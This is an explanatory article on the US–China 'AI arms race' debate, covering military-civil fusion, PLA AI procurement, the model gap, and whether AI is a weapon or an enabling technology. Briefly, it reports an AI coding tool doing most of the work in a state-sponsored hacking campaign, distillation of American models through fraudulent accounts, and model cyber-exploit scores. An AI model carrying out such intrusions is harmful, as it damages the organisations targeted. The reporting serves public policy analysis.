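# The US–China "AI arms race" debate and whether joint AI research is a security concern

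## What is the argument about?

The debate over a US–China "AI arms race" is about how the United States should treat China's progress in artificial intelligence (AI). It has been running since about 2017 and is centered on Washington. People often conflate two claims in this debate. The first is that the two countries are in an arms race over AI. The second is that when Americans train Chinese researchers, invest in Chinese start-ups, accept Chinese investment or write papers with Chinese co-authors, they strengthen China's AI and, through it, China's armed forces. Critics reject one or both claims. Many argue that AI is an enabling technology, like electricity, rather than a weapon, and that these exchanges have benefited the United States.

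The claim that the United States and China are in an AI arms race and the claim that their joint AI research is a security concern do not depend on each other. The United States and the Soviet Union had an arms race with little joint research, and two countries that are not in an arms race may still have good reason not to share a missile-guidance project.

Some of the confusion comes from the word "race". In an arms race, strictly defined, two rival states raise military spending or forces abnormally fast because of each other. "AI race" is a looser term for states or companies competing to lead in AI, whether or not for military ends. Officials in both capitals have talked in the looser way. The 2017 national AI plan from China's State Council, the country's cabinet, called AI "a new focus of international competition", as translated in DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017). In September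 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said it was important to stay ahead of China in AI development, according to *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the Chinese state-run Global Times. We can't tell from either statement whether the two militaries are arming against each other. Some specialists doubt that even the looser term fits, and a June 2026 Brookings podcast episode, *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?*, discussed the question by looking at the two countries' different AI strategies.

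### The basic concepts

Joint AI research raises security concerns because AI is dual-use, meaning it has both civilian and military uses. Software that picks out trucks in video can help a city time its traffic lights or help a drone crew find a convoy, and much of the code could be the same.

China's policy of military-civil fusion builds on this overlap. It means moving technology and people between civilian bodies and the armed forces, and the 2017 plan has a section applying it to AI (translated as "military-civilian integration"). There the State Council asks for regular channels between research institutes, universities, companies and "military industry units". It wants civilian researchers to take part in major defense projects, and it lists command and decision-making, military simulation and defense equipment among the intended uses of AI. It also wants defense AI to be put to civilian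 use. The worry for an American professor is that a partner at a Chinese university may not be able to promise that joint work will stay civilian. The plan is good evidence of what Beijing wanted in 2017, but it doesn't show how much technology then moved between the civilian and military sectors.

In its 2017 plan, the State Council also admitted that China's supply of cutting-edge AI talent was far from meeting demand. One of its remedies is talent programs, which are Chinese government schemes that pay researchers abroad to move to China or work there part-time. For example, a professor in California might spend each summer running a laboratory in Shenzhen on a Chinese stipend. The plan names one such scheme, Thousand Talents, as a way to build up the AI workforce, especially by bringing in outstanding young researchers. It also encourages what DigiChina translates as "flexible introduction",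 in which experts contribute through joint projects or technical advice without having to move. Beijing had reason to recruit abroad because, by an estimate cited in *Collaborate or Isolate?* (Elegant, 2019), nearly three-quarters of Chinese AI researchers went overseas after training in China.

The argument also covers venture capital, which is investment in young companies in return for part-ownership. Investors often get a seat on the board or regular access to the company's plans. From the American side, inbound investment is Chinese money going into American companies, and outbound investment is American money going into Chinese ones. If a fund in Shanghai buys a tenth of a robotics start-up in Boston, the fear is that the fund may learn how the robots work. If a fund in California backs an AI company in Beijing, those who see a danger worry that American cash and advice will build up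 a competitor, or a supplier to the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. Political suspicion had already begun to redirect some of this money by late 2019, when Ray Yang of Marathon Venture Partners, a China-based firm, told Elegant that Chinese technology investors were starting to look to Europe instead of the United States.

Research is the hardest of these channels to reason about because so much of it is public anyway. US policy has generally left fundamental research, meaning research intended for open publication, unrestricted. When a university paper describes a better way to train an image classifier, anyone in Beijing can read it the day it appears, whether or not one of the co-authors is Chinese. Pascale Fung, the director of an AI research center at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, made this argument in 2019, calling AI research "all open and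 global", with papers and much of the source code available to everyone. That described the field better in 2019 than it does now, because the companies with the strongest models keep them proprietary. But it mostly holds for university work, and if a collaboration produced only the published paper, stopping the collaboration would protect very little.

Those who see joint research as a security concern reply that it also produces tacit knowledge, the know-how that passes between people who work together and is not in the published paper. Someone who has spent a year in a leading laboratory knows which promising ideas failed there, which settings make a long training run collapse, and what the early signs of collapse are. Someone who had only read the laboratory's papers would have to rediscover this, at some expense. Much of the disagreement about joint research is about how much of this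 know-how there is and which way it flows.

### Timeline

- July 2017: China's State Council releases its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which sets the goal of making China the world's primary AI innovation center by 2030.
- September 2017: Russian President Vladimir Putin says that whoever leads in AI will rule the world.
- 2018: The Pentagon publishes a study of Chinese venture investment in American technology. The US Justice Department begins the China Initiative, a program against economic espionage linked to China, which it ends in 2022.
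- 2019 to 2021: The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a US government body, publishes an interim report and then a final one.
- 2025: The Trump administration publishes its AI Action Plan, which, as The Irish Times (2026) described it, lays out ways to accelerate American innovation.
- September to November 2026: The heads of leading American AI companies call for slower AI development, and politicians in Washington and Beijing push back.

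People still quote Putin's remark, made in a lesson to open the Russian school year, that whoever leads in artificial intelligence will rule the world. *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) credits it with bringing AI to the forefront of international politics. The remark is less menacing in context. Meyer (2017), in *Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World*, pointed out that Putin also called it "strongly undesirable" for anyone to gain a monopoly and promised that Russia would share its know-how if it came out ahead. Putin was not speaking for the US or China, so his remark is weak evidence about what either country is doing.

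The commission's interim report of November 2019 is more useful because it already contains both sides of the argument. The commission's members, led by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, mentioned China more than 50 times and worried about Chinese access to American military and technological information. They also acknowledged, as Elegant reported, that American academics and people in industry expected visa and export controls aimed at China to hurt the US economy, and they wanted the two countries to work together on standards for responsible AI use.

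The 2026 debate began with a different concern, the danger of the technology itself, but turned to China within days. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, one of the leading American AI companies, argued that companies must slow the rate at which they make AI models more capable so that work on the risks can keep up. His plan included an agreement with China. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), Amodei thought a ban on narrow and plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the easiest to agree on, and a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself the hardest. The proposed agreement was modeled on the Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers while leaving each side able to deter an attack.

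Neither government welcomed the idea of an AI slowdown. *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown* (Forlini, 2026) reported that President Trump answered with "Whoever wins AI, wins!" and that a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson called the American discussion "fear-mongering". House Speaker Mike Johnson said a moratorium would cost the United States its edge over China. Chinese experts told Qi that both American camps wanted to contain China. Amodei's opposition to selling China advanced chips gives this view some support, though a person can want to keep a lead and also sincerely fear the technology. The discussion was still going in November, when *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed principles for AI legislation.

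### How close are the two countries?

As of December 2026, the strongest public models are American, while the best open-weight models (those whose trained parameters anyone can download) are Chinese and about three months behind. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this lag by finding the first day a publicly available proprietary model matched each open-weight model's score on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index. On December 3, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the index with a score of 368. The top open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind, about three months further back than Kimi.

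The rough size of the gap is more reliable than the exact number. Kimi's lag was 64 days when its weights came out on November 4, and it grew to 93 because 29 days passed without a better open-weight model. Two earlier Chinese models, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K3, trailed by 130 and 95 days when they were released. These figures suggest that the gap is narrowing, but three releases are weak evidence of a trend. Epoch AI, a research group with its own index, found an average lag of four months for the best open-weight models since January 2026. Both measures compare open models with closed ones, so they only approximate the gap between China and the United States. A Chinese model with unreleased weights, for example, would not count as open. Laboratories in both countries may also have stronger models that they have not released.

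*China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), published in the state-owned China Daily, put the performance gap between American and Chinese models at around 3 percent, the lowest on record. Such percentages depend heavily on the test, and on Raschka's figures Kimi scores about 8 percent below Claude. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned that China's lag could grow to as much as nine months under US export controls and a crackdown on distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counted three American companies at the frontier and a changing group of dozens of strong Chinese ones, so a setback at one Chinese company matters less than it might seem.

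Even by the largest of these figures, China appears to have narrowed the gap since 2017, when its State Council wrote that the country lacked major original results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips. Whether American people, money and joint research helped is a separate question, as is what any of it has done for the PLA. An index of this sort ranks publicly available models and does not measure what an army can do with them.

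### Questions to keep apart

It is quite possible to side with Washington's hawks on one of the following questions and with their critics on the next.

- Is AI a weapon? If it is closer to electricity, a general-purpose technology that improves many other things, then treating all of it as an armament makes little sense, though particular military uses may still need controls.
- Is this an arms race? The answer lies in military budgets and forces, and in whether each side is reacting to the other. Speeches about winning are weak evidence, and so are model rankings.
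- What does each channel carry? A scientist who moves to Beijing takes different things along than an investor's check or a co-written paper does, and each channel can also bring something back to the United States. Evidence about one of them says little about the others.
- What do restrictions cost? A visa rule that keeps know-how from leaving can also keep a talented student from arriving, and the student might have stayed.

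## Why do many in Washington call it an AI arms race?

People who call the competition an arms race rarely set out their whole argument in one place. Their speeches, memos and articles add up to roughly this:

1. AI will shape military power.
2. The Chinese state can direct civilian AI to the PLA.
3. China acquires foreign technology systematically.
4. So American openness speeds up a military rival.

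The first premise is mostly a forecast. Armies already use AI, and *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) notes that both Russia and Ukraine fly drones that can pick out and destroy a target without a human's explicit permission. But nobody knows yet how large an advantage better AI would give one side in a major war. The second and third premises are factual claims that researchers can check against contracts, company records and known cases of theft.

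The conclusion needs more than these three premises. If China gets most of its American technology by hacking, ending student exchanges and joint papers would do little to stop the transfer. Someone who wants to restrict the exchanges has to show that they give China's military something useful that it would have had trouble getting another way.

The best historical precedent for the idea that peaceful cooperation can feed a military program is nuclear. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026), a paper from the hawkish National Institute for Public Policy, cites "Atoms for Peace", President Eisenhower's 1953 proposal to pool nuclear materials and expertise for peaceful use. Some of the technology and trained people that moved under such arrangements ended up in weapons programs, although the paper says this happened only "occasionally".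 The parallel is loose, since building a bomb takes scarce materials and reactors, while a lot of AI research is free to download.

### Who says it, and what do they mean?

Some people who talk about an AI arms race mean weapons. Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, now called the Department of War, told commanders in a January 2026 memo that military AI would be a race "for the foreseeable future" and that "speed wins" (Department of War, 2026). He wanted the newest commercial models in military use within 30 days of their public release. He considered moving too slowly a bigger risk than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that doesn't reliably do what people intend. He used the phrase "AI arms race" in a passage about buying systems whose parts the military can replace quickly. He wrote of "adversaries" but never named China. In July the Navy followed with its own strategy, announced in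 *Acting Secretary of the Navy Signs Strategy to Weaponize Data* (US Navy, 2026).

In the Washington Examiner's *China must not be allowed to win the AI arms race*, the foreign affairs analyst Sean Durns names China and makes the military case in more detail. He expects AI to speed up scouting and targeting, to make autonomous weapons tempting because they seem to promise fewer casualties, and to help China spread disinformation in peacetime. He also writes that "there is no second place" in this contest. These are all forecasts, and the last is the boldest because it assumes that a small lead in AI would decide everything else.

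Interior Secretary Doug Burgum uses the same phrase to argue for more power generation. In January 2025 he told senators that "without baseload we're going to lose the AI arms race to China" (Brown, McDermott and Dura, 2025, *Trump’s interior secretary pick Doug Burgum says U.S. needs to make more*). Baseload is electricity that flows around the clock. Burgum wanted more of it from coal to run data centers, and called this critical to national security. At a later summit, where he again argued for fossil fuels, he described losing the AI arms race as the country's biggest "existential threat", according to the Washington Examiner's *Losing AI race to China is a bigger threat than global warming*.

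Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent usually means economic and technological leadership too. In a clip that Brookings played on its podcast, he called the United States an "AI superpower" and said that China was "trailing substantially". Like Bessent, Senator Ted Cruz was not talking about weapons when he announced a hearing in May 2025 and said the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation" and avoid European-style regulation.

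Others mix the two meanings. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, has warned that falling behind China on AI would mean falling behind "economically, militarily, scientifically, educationally". Vice President JD Vance worries that if America pauses for safety, "we could find ourselves all enslaved" to Chinese-run AI, which could mean either military defeat or dependence on Chinese software. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, a bipartisan panel set up in 2023, comes closest to making the full four-step argument, and has applied it to American investment and federally funded research.

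The leaders of AI companies tend to describe the race in terms of democracy. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a critical history published in May 2026, collects many of their statements. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has warned that China could overtake the United States "economically and militarily" if it builds powerful AI first. His 2024 essay proposed that a group of allied countries scale up AI quickly while keeping key chips from their rivals. Under this plan, authoritarian states could share the economic benefits if they became liberal democracies, or else face an alliance with a superior, AI-equipped military. OpenAI has told the White House that it wants "American-led AI built on democratic principles" to prevail over the Chinese Communist Party's version. Alex Karp, the head of the defense software company Palantir, said that either "we own AI" or China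 and Russia do.

Dodge and Hochberg accept most of the hawkish argument but call it a "category error" to treat AI as a class of weapons, because it is a general-purpose capability. (In a footnote they disclose that Anthropic's Claude wrote much of this part of the paper and helped to generate its ideas.) They believe that Beijing plans to invade Taiwan, would cheat on any AI treaty and trains its models on the outputs of American ones. They also complain that the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, titled "Winning the Race", mentions China only twice and barely discusses what Beijing wants the technology for.

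### What is the PLA buying?

Chinese military planners share the first premise. They describe the PLA's modernization as a move from mechanization to "informatization" (networks and data) and then to "intelligentization" (AI and related technologies). President Xi Jinping has urged the PLA to speed up the last step. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), reports that PLA doctrine treats information as the decisive element of modern war. The aim is to paralyze an enemy by hitting its communications, sensors and command posts, with AI helping to find the weak points.

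The PLA can publish doctrine without acting on it, so Probasco and colleagues looked at what it asked companies to build. They collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from 2023 and 2024 and concentrated on those for command, intelligence, surveillance, cyber operations and targeting. One request was for a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Many were for ways to detect American ships and submarines, and others were for tools to make deepfakes or to recognize people by their gait. Several were for software to support commanders' decisions, which may appeal to the PLA because it distrusts the judgment of its own officers.

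The requests show intentions better than abilities. Most had small budgets, some had deadlines of three to six months, and none was for a major weapons system, so many were probably experiments. Probasco and colleagues don't know how many of the projects worked or whether the PLA adopted them. The documents have also gone offline, and the study omits citations to individual requests because they are sensitive, so outsiders can't easily check the examples. There are other signs that the PLA is serious, though. The September 2025 military parade featured underwater drones, unmanned ground vehicles and autonomous combat aircraft built to fly beside piloted jets, according to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*.

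A companion CSET study looked at who won the contracts, which bears directly on the second premise. McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China’s Military-Civil Fusion*, found 2,857 AI-related contract awards that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024, with 1,560 different winners. They then examined the 338 organizations that had won at least two:

| Type of supplier | Contract value | Average contract |
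|---|---|---|
| State-owned enterprises | $242.9 million | $747,340 |
| Companies reporting no state ownership | $100.8 million | $170,048 |
| Universities and research institutes | $43.4 million | $161,438 |

Of the 338 suppliers, 243 were companies that report no state ownership, and two-thirds of those were founded after 2010. The most successful of them, the speech technology company iFlytek Digital, won 20 contracts, including one for a translation system and one for decision-support software. But the old defense establishment still leads by value, with state-owned enterprises taking about 63 percent of the money. The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* found that private companies won most of the PLA's contracts in a newer niche, tools built on DeepSeek's models.

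This is good evidence that civilian AI reaches the PLA, but weaker evidence that the state directs it there. The companies had commercial reasons to bid: military contracts can pay better than civilian ones, and registered suppliers also get subsidies. In his memo, Hegseth asks American AI companies for much the same thing. China has been trying to join its civilian and defense industries since Deng Xiaoping's reforms of 1978, and Hu Jintao introduced military-civil fusion under that name in 2007. But McFaul and colleagues say it is unclear whether the policy caused the pattern they found. They also warn that many of the "private" firms almost certainly have hidden or informal ties to the state.

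The sums are modest compared with China's military budget of several hundred billion dollars a year. The 2,090 awards that listed a price totaled $535.5 million over two years, an average of about $256,000 each. The real total is surely higher, and may be much higher, because public notices leave out secret contracts. The number of awards grew by about a fifth, from 1,039 in May to December 2023 to 1,249 in the same months of 2024, the only period with full data in both years. CSET's older study *Harnessed Lightning* found 343 AI contracts in a sample of more than 66,000 procurement records, but it used a different method, so the two counts can't be compared to calculate a growth rate.

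The great majority of the private firms and research institutions in the data are not under US sanctions. This may be the most awkward finding for American universities and investors, because checking prospective partners against the government's lists would miss most of these organizations.

### How does China get foreign technology?

The third premise has strong support, some of it from AI companies. Arbel and Tokson recount Anthropic's report that three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had used roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts to run more than 16 million exchanges with its models in order to distill them. In November 2025 Anthropic also reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its coding tool against about 30 targets, including technology companies and government agencies. According to Dodge and Hochberg, the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work on its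 own, and about four of the attempted break-ins succeeded. The PLA's requests show a more ordinary route, since some were for chips designed by the American companies Nvidia and AMD.

These cases show that Chinese companies and the Chinese state want American AI and will break rules to get it, which is a reason to examine open research collaboration closely. But none of the cases involved a visiting student, a shared laboratory or a co-written paper. The distillation went through commercial accounts, the espionage was a crime, and chips fall under export controls. Showing how much American AI China has obtained through open collaboration would take separate evidence.

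### How the phrase spread

The phrase "AI arms race" was rare before 2016. In 2018, Remco Zwetsloot, Helen Toner and Jeffrey Ding found that a Google search for it had gone from fewer than 300 results to more than 50,000. *Yellow Techno-Peril* (McInerney, 2024), an article in *Big Data & Society*, cites this count and follows the phrase up to 2023. Search results are a crude measure, and they include people who used the phrase to attack it, but such a large increase is hard to explain away.

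China's national AI plan of July 2017 caused much of the alarm. That year, the consultancy Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS ran a sponsored article in The Atlantic that compared the coming contest to the space race. OpenAI's Sam Altman also told US intelligence officials that year that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do any mental task a human can). He said OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that rules on technologies such as facial recognition could make American companies fall behind Chinese ones.

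The idea then appeared in official documents. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence said in its 2021 final report that the United States "must win the AI competition" and called for tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. The Biden administration introduced broad export controls in October 2022 and restricted American investment in Chinese technology by executive order in August 2023.

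McInerney argues that American coverage in these years drew on an older story, in which East and West are rival civilizations and Asian technology threatens to overwhelm America. She compares this to the panic over Japanese industry in the 1980s. Her evidence is a close reading of American news stories, gathered through daily Google alerts in 2022 and 2023. It shows that such language was in circulation, but not how common it was or whether it influenced policy.

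In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that shook confidence in the American lead, and talk about AI competition became warlike. The next month, Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, told Wall Street analysts that "we are at war with China" and "in an AI arms race" (quoted in Povolny, 2025, *Discourse About the AI Race is Devolving into Clash of Civilizations Nonsense*).

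The Biden and Trump administrations drew very different policies from the phrase. Under Biden, officials who feared losing the race tried to keep advanced chips out of China. Under Trump, officials citing the same fear removed safety rules at home, and the White House adviser David Sacks argued that America wins if the world, China included, runs on American technology. The phrase has been used to justify both withholding chips and selling them, so it explains little about why either government chose its policy. David Edelman, a former Obama adviser, made a similar point on the Brookings podcast, calling the race in America more of "a rationalization of policy". He thought the idea of a race was more deeply built into politics and the economy in China.

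### Who gains from the phrase?

Critics say that the people who talk most about an arms race are the ones who profit from it. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer it was an "open secret" in Washington that tying a proposal to China makes it easier to get through. Palantir and the data company Scale AI both urged the Pentagon to spend more on AI because of China. Palantir has since won contracts worth up to $10 billion, and Scale won a $249 million deal in 2022. The day after Trump's 2025 inauguration, Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, told the president in a full-page newspaper advertisement that "America Must Win the AI War". Investors have benefited as well. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in a widely read 2024 essay that the free world's survival depended on beating China to AGI. He then started a fund that invests mainly in energy,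 chips and data centers and reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion.

The phrase also helps companies argue against regulation. The AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* reports that they used it to oppose a federal data protection law, a 2022 package of antitrust reforms and an AI accountability bill. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz told Californians that SB 1047, a state bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models, would "let China take the lead on AI". More recently, a group backed by technology figures paid influencers to make videos presenting China as a technological threat, according to WIRED reporting cited in Semafor's May 2026 article *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash*.

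All this is a good reason to distrust the speakers' claims when they offer no evidence, but it doesn't make the speakers wrong. Transformer concedes that some are "true believers with legitimate concerns". People on the other side of the debate have interests too. Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who wants to sell chips to China, has said it "does not matter" which country gets there first, and Durns attacks him for saying so. The research world also has financial ties. Transformer's main funder, a foundation, has also funded CSET, whose procurement studies are the best public evidence for the hawks' second premise.

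It is more useful to ask whether a claim holds up when someone without a product to sell checks it. Altman's claim about a Chinese Manhattan Project held up poorly. One of the officials who heard it concluded that it was "just being used as a sales pitch", and China's main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, doesn't mention AGI at all. The claim that the PLA is trying to equip itself with AI and turning to civilian companies for help has held up much better, because it rests on thousands of notices that the PLA itself published.

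## Is AI a weapon or an enabling technology?

Many critics of the arms race label accept that the PLA is buying AI but object to treating AI as an armament. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, set out this objection at length in 2018 in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, and others have made similar arguments since. Horowitz worked on emerging capabilities as a deputy assistant secretary at the Pentagon from 2022 to 2024, so his objection doesn't come from opposition to military use of AI.

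### Horowitz's argument

Horowitz counts AI as an enabling technology, like electricity and the internal combustion engine, because it can become part of products in farming, manufacturing and medicine as well as in war. Electricity and the engine improve many other technologies, and an engine can move a tank or a tractor. Horowitz contrasts them with technologies that have a single purpose, such as bullets and missiles, which engineers design to damage a target, and telephones, which they design to connect people in different places.

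He then describes three things AI could do for an army. It can direct machines, such as drones that fly in a swarm without a pilot for each one. It can interpret information, for example by finding vehicles in hours of video. It can also help with command and control, where several AI systems would together analyze a battle, forecast what comes next and direct people or other algorithms. Directing machines comes closest to what most people would call a weapon, but even there the AI is only one component. An MQ-9 Reaper drone flown by an algorithm would look the same from outside as one flown remotely by a person.

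His example of interpreting information is the most relevant one for joint research. An algorithm that tags people's vacation photos has to recognize and name things in an image quickly. So does one that labels objects in drone video, which was the aim of Project Maven, then a new Pentagon program. A joint US–Chinese paper on the method could therefore serve either use.

Horowitz concludes that inventing a technology matters less than using it well. The British Navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918, but it was the best at fighting with battleships and wanted carriers mainly to launch planes that could spot targets for them. The American and Japanese navies had less invested in battleships and used the carrier as a mobile airfield, which transformed naval warfare. Even after everyone understood the idea, it was hard to copy. The Soviet Union tried for decades to master carrier warfare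 and failed.

Horowitz expects something similar with AI. A military can easily adopt a tool that doesn't disrupt its hierarchy. Maven was such a tool, since no high-status branch depended on people watching drone footage. The X-47B, a drone that could take off from and land on a carrier by itself, threatened the established order more, and the US military didn't fund its production. Horowitz warns that the United States could end up like the Royal Navy, an inventor surpassed by others.

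In most of the historical cases, both sides could get the technology, and organization determined which side gained from it. The cases therefore don't show that a rival's access to the technology is unimportant, and the argument over joint research is about that access.

### Would military AI spread quickly or slowly?

An early lead is worth more if others can't easily copy it. Horowitz's 2018 article gives two scenarios and doesn't choose between them.

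In the first scenario, the AI that armies need is close to the AI that companies sell. Companies copy each other for profit, researchers publish their methods, and some firms give away their tools, as Google did with TensorFlow in 2015, so no country keeps a lead for long. Many countries and companies would compete, making the contest more like the rivalry over steel and chemicals in the late 19th century than the two-sided space race. The leading armies would have AI of about the same quality and would need another advantage, perhaps more drones or better organization. Horowitz points to the Battle of France in 1940, when both sides had tanks, radios and aircraft but the Germans had worked out how to combine them.

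In the second scenario, the AI that matters most in war has no civilian counterpart. Few companies need anything like software that runs a battle at machine speed. Even image recognition, which has civilian uses, may need extra protection against hacking and deception before soldiers can rely on it. A rival would have to steal such systems or learn to build its own, so the first country to field them could keep its lead for some time. This would favor armies that are already strong, if they were willing to reorganize.

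Training an advanced algorithm takes a lot of expensive hardware, which favors rich countries. But the finished algorithm is software and needs far less computing power to run, so poorer countries could use it too.

In both scenarios, Horowitz expects a security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make another less secure and lead it to respond. AI may worsen the dilemma because progress is hard to observe. Governments can watch a rival build an aircraft carrier, but they can't easily tell how good its software is, and may assume the worst.

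Neither scenario alone gives much reason to worry about an ordinary university collaboration. If commercial AI spreads quickly, China will get it anyway. If the valuable military AI comes out of defense laboratories, a professor who works on photo tagging has none of it to share. The worrying case combines the two, with civilian laboratories producing AI that matters a great deal to armies and requires tacit knowledge to reproduce.

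### Later versions of the claim

Pascal and Hwang (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence Isn't an Arms Race*, described machine learning as a toolbox with uses ranging from recognizing objects in images to composing symphonies, and asked what "winning" at it would mean. In their view, AI was "not a strategic weapon" and would, for the foreseeable future, probably bring only incremental improvements to existing weapons, drones and battlefield awareness. They wanted the United States to outpace its rivals in military AI, but thought military uses shouldn't dominate American policy. They also wanted Chinese and American researchers to work together on problems such as disaster response and pandemics.

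Paul Scharre's *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) also compares AI to electricity and the combustion engine, and makes a separate argument about military spending. Scharre expects the larger long-term advantages to come from civilian uses, because productivity gains compound from year to year.

James Lewis goes further in an article for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), a think tank, calling AI a software tool that is "not easily made lethal." He sees its development as mainly a business competition, in which revenue and market share are the best measures of success. He notes that nobody talked about an "internet arms race" 25 years ago, although the internet changed a great deal. He advises the United States to speed up its own research and connect more easily with research in the rest of the world, since trying to hinder opponents can hurt American innovation.

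In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Scholars tended to agree that AI competition as a whole isn't an arms race, mainly because AI is a general-purpose technology. But they accepted that it could include an arms race in military applications, which is what many hawks are worried about.

Horowitz still sees AI as an enabling technology rather than a weapon, but he also wants the US military to adopt it faster. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, published in 2026, he again calls AI a general-purpose technology and writes that technological leadership is "less than half the battle" for military power. In an interview that year, published as Texas National Security Review's *Challenges and Opportunities for AI in Military Systems*, he said that AI could be in every military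 system within a decade and complained that the Pentagon had been slow to expand its use of AI that already works.

### Does the argument hold for general models?

Horowitz's 2018 article is explicitly about narrow AI, meaning systems that do one constrained task, such as the Go-playing program AlphaGo. He expected narrow applications to be the most likely to affect armies over the following two decades. He mentioned artificial general intelligence only briefly, to say that no country was likely to get so far ahead in it that others couldn't catch up. The leading models of 2026 are not narrow in this sense, because the same model can draft a letter, write a program and look for security holes in someone else's program.

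In October 2026, Moonshot ran what amounts to a test of whether a developer can separate the dangerous uses of such a model from the rest. Before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro, the company removed cyber-related data from the model's training material and from the environments in which it learned by trial and error, while trying to keep its general coding skills. Moonshot said it didn't want to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to Baptista (2026), in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. It also measured a version trained without the cuts. The in-house test consisted of finding and exploiting real software flaws in a controlled environment, and Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reported these scores:

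| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (the predecessor) | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts removed only 9.5 points of a 57-point improvement. If hacking were a separate part of the model, like a warhead that can be detached from a rocket, they might have brought the score back close to Kimi K3's. Other explanations are possible, since filters miss things and the two generations of Kimi also differ in other ways.

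The most likely explanation is still that most of the gain came from the model becoming a better programmer. The cuts had some effect, since the share of tasks the model failed doubled from 9.5 to 19 percent. But the model still solves about four in five tasks, even though Moonshot was trying to remove this ability.

This partly supports Horowitz. The ability to attack software comes with the ability to write and repair it, as one would expect of an enabling technology. But in hacking, the line between an enabling technology and a weapon is thin. An engine does no damage until someone builds a tank around it, while a model that can find a flaw and write the code to exploit it needs much less built around it. In the espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in 2025, the AI did most of the work. Lewis may be right that AI is hard to make lethal, if that means killing people, but turning it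 against a company's computers is apparently not as hard.

Tests of hacking ability also give some evidence about how fast such skills spread. Earlier in 2026, CAISI, the US government's center for testing AI models, and its British counterpart evaluated Kimi K3. K3 scored 32 percent on ExploitBench, a test of developing working attacks, which was better than the leading open-weight model of June. But it did badly on the hardest part. In 41 tasks involving flaws in Chrome's engine for running web programs, K3 never ran code of its own choosing, while the most capable comparison models did so in 20 on average, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. By October, Kimi's score on Moonshot's own test had more than doubled.

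That looks more like Horowitz's fast scenario than his slow one, although the two tests differ and Moonshot says its model remains behind the best closed ones. Elbaum (2026) similarly argues in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* that rivals don't have to break into the Pentagon's systems if they can copy the public models underneath them. But copying may have limits. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggested that distillation might explain why K3 was so far behind on hacking.

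Horowitz would probably reply that weapons are different. In *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations in October 2026, he and Lauren Kahn of CSET wrote that software on board a weapon needs narrow, well-defined functions, and that it isn't yet clear what a large language model would add. This is a reasonable point about drones and missiles, but it doesn't cover hacking, where the general model itself can carry out the attack, or the software that helps commanders choose targets.

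### Maven in the Iran war

Project Maven, Horowitz's example from 2018, has since grown into the Maven Smart System, which Palantir developed. The United States used it in Operation Epic Fury, the air and missile campaign against Iran that began on February 28, 2026. American forces hit 1,000 targets on the first day and more than 13,000 by April 9, according to Vision of Humanity's *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare*. Klare (2026) reported in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that, according to senior US officials, the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify the top-priority targets and to help choose the weapons.

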